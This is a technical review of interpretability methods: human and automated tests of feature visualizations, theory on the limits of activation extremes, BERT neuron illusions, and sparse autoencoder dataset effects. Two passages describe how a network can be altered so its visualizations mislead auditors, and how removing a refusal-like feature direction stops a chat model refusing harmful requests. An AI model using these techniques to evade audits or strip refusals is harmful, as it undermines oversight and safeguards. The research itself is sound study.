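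A unit might respond to different things at different activation strengths, in which case reference images chosen for extreme activations would be a poor guide to its other responses. The researchers thought this unlikely because, in the units they checked, the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. This is weak evidence, since responses to several different patterns can combine into a smooth distribution. Either way, a person who has seen only the strongest examples, whether optimized or natural, knows little about how a unit responds to most photographs. The original scores of 82% and 92% are best cases by design, because Borowski and colleagues chose extreme query images to measure the most that the reference images could convey.

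### What the prediction task measures

Testing people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of two images as people do. Write q⁺ and q⁻ for the query images that excite the unit strongly and weakly, E⁺ and E⁻ for the corresponding sets of reference images, and s(q, E) for the average similarity between a query image and a set. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

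p = σ(α · [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)]),

where σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5, and α sets how confident the program is. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of query images.

These scores correlated with human accuracy across units at 0.80. The human data were noisy enough that even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested the scores on units that people had not yet seen, choosing the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in each of two networks. A further 236 participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, as expected from the scores.

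The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using dataset examples as reference images. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The researchers also followed a network through training, and its average score peaked after one pass through the data and then declined. They suggest that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replace them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognize.

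The program predicts human accuracy well, even though it only compares how images look and has no information about what the unit computes. This suggests that one can do well at the task mainly by noticing resemblances, although people might reach the same answers in another way. This interpretation fits the explanation above for why photographs lost their advantage when both query images showed the same scene.

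The formula also allows a shortcut. If the strongly activating reference images are equally similar to both query images, the two terms containing E⁺ cancel, leaving s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻). This is positive whenever the weakly activating query image looks more like the weakly activating reference images than the other query image does, and the program then scores above chance without using any information about what excites the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from the human experiments. People can easily conclude from the weakly activating images that the unit does not detect corn. This is enough to answer correctly, even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common.

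This shortcut cannot explain the whole advantage of natural images. When Borowski and colleagues showed participants a single reference image, there were no weakly activating images to exploit, and photographs still led by nine points. The shortcut may have contributed to the 19-point lead with nine images of each kind. Three participants said that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions. Future experiments could measure the effect with the control in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which replaces the strongly activating reference images with uninformative ones. If people still score above 50%, they must be relying on something other than understanding what excites the unit.

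A low score is ambiguous too. The reference images may fail to convey what the unit responds to, or the unit may not respond to any single thing a person could recognize. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* raises the same problem for language models. Researchers usually generate a one-sentence explanation of each sparse autoencoder feature, then measure how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activation in new text. The score therefore depends on the quality of both the explanation and the feature. Comparisons between whole networks have this problem, but the comparison between natural and optimized images largely avoids it because both kinds of image describe the same units.

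Different measures can also rank networks differently. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear and how similar a unit's dataset examples would look to people, and checks these measures in user studies. Among convolutional networks, it usually found the smaller, less accurate ones less interpretable. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that more accurate classifiers score lower, and is a reason not to treat either score as a measure of interpretability in general.

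The human experiments used feature visualization methods from 2017 or close descendants of them, and the methods have improved since. *VITAL* (2025) uses statistics of real images to guide the optimization. In a study with 58 participants, its pictures described given labels and images better than those of earlier methods, so the gap may have narrowed. But neither this study nor the clarity ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected tested whether people can predict a unit's responses. To show that newer visualizations match dataset examples, researchers would have to repeat the original experiment, preferably with query images that produce less extreme responses.

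### Responses to unfamiliar inputs

All the query images in these experiments were photographs, some with a patch over them. Borowski and colleagues responded to the objection that this favours natural reference images by arguing that people mainly need explanations of how units behave on natural inputs. They also pointed out that advocates had claimed visualizations would be more precise because they are not tied to natural images, and that this precision did not help people here. Both replies are reasonable for natural inputs, but they leave open which kind of reference image would be better for inputs unlike the training data.

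The answer can reverse for the small unit introduced earlier, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + 10 · ReLU(x2 − 3). Suppose a participant always picks the query closer to the reference. The natural reference is (1, 0) and the optimized one is (5, 5). Both queries are natural, one with x1 = 1 and the other with x1 = 0, and x2 can take any value between −1 and 1 in each. The natural reference then always leads to the right choice. The optimized reference does so about 85% of the time, and fails only when the query with x1 = 0 has a much larger x2 than the other. In the human experiments, too, optimized images were useful but natural ones were better.

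Now let the queries be (1, 0) and (0, 4), to which the unit responds with 1 and 10. The second query is off-distribution. A participant who sees the natural reference wrongly chooses (1, 0), while one who sees the optimized reference correctly chooses (0, 4). However, the correct choice depends on the search having found the larger term. If the search had stopped at (5, 0.5), a participant who saw that reference would also choose wrongly.

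The human experiments therefore don't show whether natural or optimized images are the better guide to unfamiliar inputs. The counterfactual task comes closest to testing this, since a camera wouldn't normally record a square patch. But the patches barely affected the network. For 97.8% of the images, its five most likely labels still overlapped with those for the uncovered photograph, so the task provides little evidence about very unfamiliar inputs.

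A direct test would use both optimized and natural reference images with both familiar and unfamiliar query images. The unfamiliar queries should not come from the search that produced the optimized references, because those references would then have the same kind of advantage that photographs had here. Drawings, images from a different camera or images containing a planted trigger would be fairer. Researchers have asked people to identify planted faults from synthesized images, which comes closer to this use. An optimized image's reliability as a guide to other inputs also depends on whether the network processes it the same way it processes those inputs.

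## Whether networks process optimized images as they process photographs

The two-input unit introduced earlier responds to its optimized input mostly through a term that natural data never activates. A real network has millions of weights, so nobody can tell from its formula whether the same thing is happening, but a researcher can compare how the layers between the image and the unit respond to optimized images and to photographs. If an optimized image for the label "cat" excites many of the same intermediate units as a photograph of a cat, the optimized image probably shows something that matters in photographs too. If it excites different units, it may explain only the network's response to that one image.

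Borowski and colleagues found that their optimized images almost always excited a unit about ten times as strongly as natural images did. When they stopped the search once the activation reached a natural level, the images looked no more natural, had less colour contrast and showed hardly any recognizable features. A higher activation is also not a sign of a clearer picture. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes searches for stimuli that excite a face-selective area in a model of brain responses. The runs consistently produced something like a face, but the run with the highest activation did not produce the clearest one.

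### A layer-by-layer check

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared the activations that optimized images and photographs produce in each layer of InceptionV1. They studied units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class, so it is clear what it should respond to. They picked ten classes at random and made ten feature visualizations for each, using the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. They compared these with validation photographs that the network had labelled correctly.

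To compare two images at a given layer, they ranked the layer's activations for each image and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Because it depends only on the order, it doesn't fall merely because one image activates the whole layer more strongly.

The raw correlation is hard to interpret, since any two images have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore calculated three averages for each layer: the similarity between photographs of the same class (s_same), between photographs of different classes (s_diff), and between visualizations and photographs of their own class (s_vis). They then rescaled the last of these:

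score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

The score is 1 if a visualization of a cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. If the three averages in some layer were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.32, the score would be 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.

The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some rise is expected because the search changes the image until the last layer responds as intended, and the layers just before it must produce activations that cause that response. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in late layers can still come from different activations in earlier layers.

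They concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. How strongly the result supports this conclusion depends on what a low score means and how widely the result holds.

### What a low score means

Geirhos and colleagues accept that low similarity in early layers is harmless. These layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and a picture can show what a cat looks like without matching photographs in any of these, as a line drawing does. But they argue that a useful visualization should at least be processed like photographs in the middle and later layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects and more complex concepts. The visualizations did not meet this standard in many of the middle layers.

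The measure may exaggerate the difference, though, because it compares each channel's activations in two images position by position. Photographs of one class often share a layout, with the object near the middle, whereas optimized images tend to repeat a pattern across the whole frame. An optimized image could therefore score low even if the network detected every eye and ear in it just as it would in a photograph. Averaging each channel over all positions before ranking would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

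A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail the check only because they are off-distribution. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is different enough to lower the accuracy of standard classifiers by 10–15%. NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class resembled one another more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs of their class, except in the last few layers.

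This control is weaker than it looks because it compares unfamiliar photographs with one another rather than with familiar ones. A network could process all NINCO photographs of one class alike and still process them quite differently from anything in ImageNet. A more direct control would compare ImageNet-V2 photographs with ImageNet photographs of the same class. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that visualizations may just be further from ImageNet than NINCO is. That would explain the low scores, but it wouldn't make the visualizations a better guide to how networks process photographs.

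A more serious limitation is that the test covers only last-layer units, for ten classes in one network. Interpretability researchers mostly visualize units in the middle of a network, where there are fewer layers between the image and the unit in which optimized images and photographs could be processed differently. For the curve unit that Cammarata and colleagues studied, drawings and photographs supported the same explanation. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. The one partial replication is *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which introduces a method described below and also found that conventional visualizations for a class take a different path through the network from photographs of that class.

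### What a function's extremes determine

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations have nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs. When they altered InceptionV1 this way, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, cannot rely on feature visualizations of a network that somebody else trained.

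They then asked whether a better search could solve the problem, and proved that no method based only on the most and least exciting inputs can guarantee a correct explanation. To see why, suppose one unit takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs x, while another outputs x⁵⁰. Both have their lowest output, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so a perfect search gives identical results for both. But at x = 0.9, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second about 0.005.

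The theorem generalizes this. Suppose someone knows a unit's lowest and highest activations, f_min and f_max, and the inputs that produce them, and wants to predict its activation for any other input. They could always guess the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, which is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. According to the theorem, no rule based only on this information can guarantee a smaller error, whatever the two extremes are.

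The proof uses two units that differ as much as possible halfway between the extremes. Each takes one input, x, between 0 and 1. The first outputs 0 up to x = 0.5, then rises linearly to 1 at x = 1. The second rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays there. Both have a minimum at x = 0 and a maximum at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Any single prediction for that input is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The extremes therefore don't even determine whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

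A small neural network can compute either function exactly, so knowing that the unit belongs to a network does not help. Each function is also the best fit to some set of data, so knowing that the network fits some data as well as possible does not help either. Of the function classes that Geirhos and colleagues considered, the extremes guarantee exact prediction for only two: constant functions, and straight-line functions of a single input, for which two points determine the line. If the activation is known to change no faster than some sufficiently low limit, one can also tell from the extremes which of them a new activation is closer to.

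Even a weighted sum of two inputs is too complicated. Take two units with inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x1, x2) = 0.9 · x1 + 0.1 · (1 − x2)

g(x1, x2) = 0.1 · x1 + 0.9 · (1 − x2)

The functions f and g both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0). At (1, 1), f outputs 0.9 and g outputs 0.1. The search pushes every input to its limit, however small its weight. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regularizer could solve this problem for weighted sums. For example, a strong enough L2 penalty makes the search move each input in proportion to its weight, unless the input reaches its limit. No comparable remedy is known for the complicated functions that units in real networks compute.

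### From the theorem to trained networks

The theorem shows that units with misleading extremes can exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often training produces something similar. Answering that would require a much better understanding of which functions networks tend to learn.

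The human experiments suggest that many trained units are not worst cases, because people who saw optimized images predicted responses well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues say this does not contradict the theorem, because a way of interpreting the images that works for one unit must fail for some other unit with the same extremes, and the viewer cannot tell which unit they have. That is correct, but if people succeed on 82% of questions about randomly chosen units, they still have good reason to expect similar success on other units of that network, provided the new inputs are of the same kind. They have no guarantee, however, and no evidence about inputs of a different kind.

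Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler units are easier to interpret, as the theory suggests. For 84 units, they started searches from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. People tended to predict units better when the gradient turned less in the first few steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure of simplicity, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relation (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which seems fair given that only one of the two measures supports the theory.

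Two units can share the same nine top photographs and respond differently to every other image, and Geirhos and colleagues say that the proof of their theorem extends to this case. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer dataset examples to optimized images. The layer check favours dataset examples, but only because they are photographs and so pass by definition.

They advise using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. If an optimized image suggests that a unit detects fur, a researcher can test that hypothesis on photographs with and without fur. They also recommend always looking at dataset examples, but warn that someone with access to the network can manipulate those too. They ask anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run the layer check on it, though passing would not prove that the method is reliable. For example, if every cow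 in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

### Pulling optimized images towards photographs

If networks process optimized images differently from photographs, an obvious response is to make the optimized images more like photographs. Several methods do this, but they constrain different things.

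Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that visualizations of a modern network contained far more fine detail than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so the optimization can still produce shapes but can't fill the image with speckle.

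For each of three networks, 500 images were made and given to six other classifiers. The classifiers recognized the intended class in 48% to 97% of MACO's images, depending on the pair of networks, and in 20% to 64% of images made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. In a study with 174 people, MACO's images also helped participants more on the task in which a patch covers part of a photograph.

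Fel and colleagues did not run the layer check, but they took a related measurement, the distance between a visualization and photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. MACO's images were closer on all three networks. Without a corresponding distance for photographs, these numbers don't show whether the images are close enough to count as natural. The constraint doesn't ensure that they are, since an image can have exactly the right magnitudes and still look like nothing in particular.

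*VITAL* adjusts an image so that its intermediate activations resemble those of photographs, instead of maximizing a unit's activation. To visualize a class, it uses about 50 photographs of that class as references. For each channel in several layers, it sorts the activations from the generated image and those from the references, then adjusts the image to reduce the difference between the two lists. Sorting discards positions, so an eye may appear anywhere in the image, but too many eyes would produce more high activations than the references do. For units inside the network, the references are small patches of photographs that excite the unit. In this case, the method also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response. This is meant to keep out features that merely accompany the cause, such as grass behind a bird.

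The images were made for ResNet50. The table shows how often ResNet50 and CLIP, a separately trained model that matches images to text, recognized the intended class.

| Images | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert | 21.3% | 6.7% |

For photographs that ResNet50 labels correctly, CLIP scores 69.1%, so VITAL's images are almost as recognizable as real ones.

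The margin over the older methods is less certain. ResNet50 recognized surprisingly few of the MACO images made for it, given that Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of those made for a similar network. The results for 90 inner units raise the same doubt. *VITAL* compares each unit's response to a generated image with its response to the 50 photographs that excite it most. The generated image produced the stronger response 56% of the time with VITAL, but only 26% with MACO and 31% with the oldest method. Borowski and colleagues, however, had found that optimized images were about ten times as exciting as natural ones. The older methods may have been poorly tuned for this comparison.

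*VITAL* does not report the layer check either. Its images would probably do well on it, but that would be weak evidence that networks process them as they process photographs, because the method adjusts the images to produce the same kinds of activations that the check compares.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over words instead of pixels to find images that excite a target unit in a classifier. A language model fills in the blanks of a short prompt, the image generator Stable Diffusion turns the prompt into an image, and the classifier processes the image. The gradient passes back through all three models to guide the choice of words. The search can therefore find only images that Stable Diffusion can generate from a short description.

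DEXTER's prompts were tested on 30 ImageNet classes by generating 100 images per class and counting how many activated that class. In classes with features that researchers had labelled as genuine parts of the object, DEXTER's prompts succeeded 88 times on average, barely more than the class name alone (86). In classes with features labelled as spurious, meaning things that tend to accompany the object but aren't part of it, DEXTER's prompts succeeded 63 times and the class name 43 times. DEXTER's search seems to have found surroundings that the class name leaves out, though the results varied widely between classes.

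Carnemolla and colleagues did not run the layer check. A generator also makes the images harder to interpret, as both Fel and colleagues and *VITAL* stress. If the picture for "tiger" contains a jungle, the classifier may respond to jungles, or Stable Diffusion may simply tend to put tigers in them. Carnemolla and colleagues tested for one version of this problem by starting the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the tiger class, and report that the search still found features of the right class.

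**Distance from a photograph.** The method that did undergo the check is *Feature Accentuation*. It starts from a photograph x₀ and searches for a changed image x that maximizes

a(x) − λ · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

where a is the unit's activation, h is the list of activations in an early layer and λ sets how strongly the search must keep to the original. At moderate values of λ, the resulting images took a path through the network even closer to that of photographs of the class than those photographs did to one another's. With λ = 0 they drifted towards conventional visualizations, and with a very high λ they hardly changed. As with *VITAL*, the penalty acts on some of the activations that the check measures, so the good result is partly built in.

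The same paper shows how such an image can still mislead. A search for changes that would raise the "school bus" output for a photograph of an iguana added parts of a school bus. That output was among those the photograph inhibited most, so the network had not detected anything bus-like in the iguana. The paper therefore recommends showing the changes only where a separate method indicates that the original photograph contributed to the response.

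### Whether a natural-looking image hides unnatural behaviour

Optimized images that are constrained to look natural can still expose a network's faults, because many faults also show up on ordinary photographs. For the class "dog sled", DEXTER's images for the five most active units in the second-to-last layer matched the researchers' labels, which indicate that none of the five responds to a sled. Carnemolla and colleagues also applied DEXTER to a classifier for blond hair whose training photographs included few blond men. DEXTER found words without needing any photographs, and the researchers used those words to identify the groups of photographs on which such a classifier does badly. They then trained a new classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training.

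Any method that keeps to natural inputs will miss behaviour that occurs only on unnatural ones, as in the example of the two-input unit. Each of the constraints above misses some behaviour of this kind. MACO cannot produce an image whose fine detail is much stronger than in the average photograph, even if the network responds strongly to such detail. *VITAL* would suppress an intermediate unit that is inactive on all the reference photographs, because it pushes the image to reproduce that inactivity. DEXTER cannot find a pattern that no short prompt describes.

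Fel and colleagues recognize this problem, noting that an informative visualization may have to leave the range of natural images and would then score worse on their measures. In their own experiments, removing the random crops and the added noise from MACO's search raised the target unit's activation from about 5 to 12 but made the images less like photographs. The more natural images therefore lacked some of what activates the unit, though we can't tell from the activations whether the missing part was worth knowing about.

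The tiny image changes used in adversarial attacks come from a search that is essentially activation maximization. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use the same procedure both to interpret and to attack a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They write that the speckled images produced by an unconstrained search exploit sensitivities that people cannot see. Speckle is useless for explaining how a network recognizes a bee in a photograph, but it is evidence of how someone could make the network detect a bee where there is none. A regularizer that removes the speckle makes the explanation more readable but the weakness harder to notice.

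An unconstrained search does not reliably find such behaviour either. It can stop at a local maximum, and the image it finds may be impossible to interpret. Researchers face the same choice with language models, where they can let a search use any string of characters or restrict it to readable text.

None of these papers tests directly whether a constraint hides behaviour that an unconstrained search would find. *Feature Accentuation* offers a convenient way to test this, because a single number, λ, controls how far the image may depart from natural processing. A researcher could give a network a known response to an unnatural pattern, run the search at several values of λ, and see at which value the pattern disappears from the images. Even without such a test, researchers should publish visualizations at more than one constraint strength. Patterns that appear at every strength are more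 likely to matter for photographs, while those that appear only under a weak constraint may reflect behaviour that photographs would never reveal.

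## Explanations drawn from one body of text and tested on another

So far, this report has used photographs to judge explanations that come from artificial inputs, but every collection of natural data is also a selection. Suppose the two-input unit introduced earlier, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + 10 · ReLU(x2 − 3), receives inputs from a second natural collection, in which x2 lies between 2 and 5 instead of between −1 and 1. The top dataset example in this collection scores 21, and 20 of that comes from x2. The first collection suggests that the unit detects x1, while the second suggests that it detects large x2. Language models are a good place to look for this problem because collections of text differ widely in subject and style.

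### One neuron in several collections

BERT is an early language model whose last layer summarizes a sentence in 768 numbers, one per neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For a given neuron, they then looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

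For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked what a song means. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters pulled things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each set would have supported a confident explanation of the neuron, but the three explanations would have had nothing in common.

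People can find patterns in almost anything, so the researchers also judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Two people judged each set.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
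| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top examples therefore had more in common than random sentences did. But the pattern usually depended on which collection the examples came from. Across the four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron on average.

The top examples for random directions shared a pattern as often as those for neurons did, although there is no particular reason to expect training to give a random direction a meaning. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the unit to detect that pattern.

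Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple linear classifier could separate most of them. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore come from a different region in each collection. These sentences often had similar activations along that direction, so there was no reason to treat one collection's top examples as the true ones.

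The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. To test this, the researchers measured how closely the distances among a unit's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, sets of top sentences with a pattern scored 0.026 on average, and sets without one scored 0.010. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are low. The paper's conclusion that the patterns come mainly from these neighbourhoods of similar sentences seems stronger than this evidence allows.

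The third cause is the annotators, who reported from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction. The researchers also checked whether a few odd sentences caused the illusion. In the Quora collection, the most unusual 1% of sentences filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 1% or 10% of sentences.

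### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a network's activations can represent a concept:

- A *global concept* has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along the direction leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
- A *dataset-level concept* also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one collection occupies.
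- A *local concept* has no direction. Sentences about mathematics might form a cluster, for example, without any direction along which text in general becomes more mathematical.

Top examples alone cannot distinguish these three cases, because each can produce ten sentences on the same topic. The researchers therefore looked at whole collections. For each neuron, they divided every collection into fifths by activation and counted how often each of 915 common words and symbols appeared in each fifth. If a word becomes steadily more or less frequent from the lowest fifth to the highest, the neuron's direction is related to that word in that collection.

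Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of the neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed a trend in all four collections, but if trends arose at random and independently in each collection, this would happen for only about one pair in 13 million. Some global directions therefore exist, although only 6% to 8% of the trends in any one collection appeared in all four. The words with the most consistent trends included "can", "is" and "was", so the trends that carry over may reflect grammar or style more than subject matter.

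These results come from one layer of one small model, and the researchers looked at earlier layers only informally. Their advice to test an explanation on several collections still applies more widely. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite the BERT result in *Position*, a paper on what a science of AI would require, and propose a stricter test. They want an explanation to predict behaviour on new data where the proposed mechanism still applies but the likely shortcuts no longer work. For neuron 221, a researcher could write questions about the meaning of poems and dated sentences about songs. The researcher could also look beyond the collections by searching for text that maximizes the activation, though this has its own difficulties.

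### How the training text shapes a sparse autoencoder

One possible response is that single neurons are the wrong units to explain. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called *superposition*. Sparse autoencoders try to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design, which has two parts. The *encoder* takes a layer's activation h and computes a strength for each of many features:

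z = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc).

The *dictionary*, or decoder, contains one direction per feature. Multiplying each direction by its feature's strength and adding up the results gives the *reconstruction*:

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec.

Training adjusts both parts to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the feature strengths. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero, so a few features must account for each activation. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word).

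The choice of text determines which directions the autoencoder learns. It also affects how researchers name each feature, because they usually do so by looking at the feature's dataset examples, as with neurons.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) isolated the first effect. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same small chat model, with the same settings and the same amount of text. One used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other used conversations with chatbots. On chat text, the chat-trained autoencoder explained 81% of the variation in the activations and the web-trained one explained 75%. On web text, the chat-trained one explained 74% and the web-trained one 81%.

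The two autoencoders differed much more in how they represented refusal. Earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction" in chat models, the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. A single feature from the chat-trained autoencoder approximated this direction so well that it took more than 32 features from the web-trained one to do better. The chat-trained autoencoder's most important feature for refusal was active at the end of harmful requests, while the web-trained autoencoder's was often active at the end of the model's own replies, a position with no obvious connection to refusal.

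Removing the direction of the chat-trained, refusal-like feature from the model's activations also had the expected effect: the model stopped refusing many harmful requests, slightly more than when Kissane and colleagues removed the refusal direction itself. Removing the best web-trained feature worked less well. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text for an autoencoder with about 32,000 features to learn one for them. The training text even mattered more than the model, since an autoencoder trained on chat text with the model as it was before chat training recovered the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model.

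However, they trained only one autoencoder on each collection, and autoencoders trained on the same text can differ a lot. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that autoencoders with 131,000 features that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. Finding a feature in one autoencoder but not in another is therefore weak evidence about the text. The results for refusal are stronger, because several measures agree and the effect of the text recurred with a second version of the model. Estimating the size of this effect would still require training autoencoders from more sets of random starting weights.

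### When new text rotates the active directions

A dictionary trained on web text can lack a feature for refusal. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, describe a more general problem. A layer's activations are concentrated in relatively few of the available directions, and these directions span the layer's *active subspace*. An autoencoder learns a dictionary suited to the active subspace of its training text. If a distribution shift rotates this subspace, the dictionary misses part of the new activations.

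A layer with two neurons shows how much of a signal a dictionary can lose when activations rotate. Suppose that on familiar text every activation lies along the horizontal axis, so the dictionary needs only the direction (1, 0). On new text, every activation lies along a line tilted by 30 degrees. An activation of length 1 is then (cos 30°, sin 30°), or about (0.87, 0.5). The dictionary can reproduce the 0.87 but not the 0.5. If we measure the strength of a signal by its squared length, the loss is 0.5² = 0.25, or 25%. The loss would be only 3% for a 10-degree rotation and 100% for a 90-degree rotation.

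For a subspace with r dimensions, Lim and colleagues define the *faithfulness gap* Δ by

Δ² = 2 · (sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θᵣ),

where the θs are the angles between the dictionary's main subspace and the active subspace for the new text. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the average squared lengths of the new activations along their d principal directions. Even the best r-dimensional subspace may lose something, so the relevant quantity is the excess loss, meaning how much more the dictionary's subspace loses than the best one. They prove that

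(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)/2 · Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d)/2 · Δ².

In the example, r = 1, λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0 and Δ² = 2 · 0.25 = 0.5, so both bounds equal 0.25. If a fifth of the new signal instead lies at right angles to the tilted line, then λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.2. The best single direction loses 20% and the old one loses 35%, so the excess is 15%, which again equals both bounds. A second result shows that the gap cannot be large if the average products of pairs of neuron activations barely change between the old text and the new.

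The theorem covers only the r strongest directions of the dictionary. The dictionaries tested had 32 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, so they could probably express much of what lay outside the subspace those directions span, though perhaps not with a few well-understood features. The loss in the theorem is therefore a proxy for an explanation's quality.

### Repairing the dictionary

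Lim and colleagues also propose a repair that needs about 2,000 activations from the new text. It first rotates the dictionary into the new active subspace, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least. It then adjusts the individual directions to reconstruct the new activations more accurately, with penalties that keep them close to their rotated versions. The encoder stays the same, so each input still activates the same features. The calculation took half a second for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, whereas training a new autoencoder on 100 million tokens took about 39 minutes.

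They tested the repair on three kinds of new text. For each input, they removed the 32 most important features and measured how much the model's output changed. A larger change suggests that the explanation identified features the model relies on. The table gives the scores for sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small.

| New text | Original dictionary | Retrained autoencoder | Repaired dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
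| Web pages newer than the model | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.871 |
| Financial filings | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.809 |
| Prompts that induce false answers | 1.134 | 1.276 | 1.303 |

The repair also reduced the effect of the reconstructions on the model's prediction error. When the researchers replaced the model's activations on the third kind of text with reconstructions, the error changed by 0.0406 with the original dictionary and by 0.0017 with the repaired one. Results on Pythia-1.4B, a larger model, were similar, although retraining sometimes did slightly better than the repair. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model they tested, the repair raised the removal score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

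These scores show how much the repair helps, but they don't establish that the problem was rotation. An experiment with transcoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders that predicts a block's output from its input, raises doubts about that. On GPT-2 Small and the third kind of text, rotation alone necessarily reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but the removal score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Adjusting the directions without first rotating them raised the score to 0.85 but left most of the gap. Doing both gave a score of 0.96. Rotation therefore helped only when combined with the adjustment, and closing the gap is not enough to make an explanation faithful.

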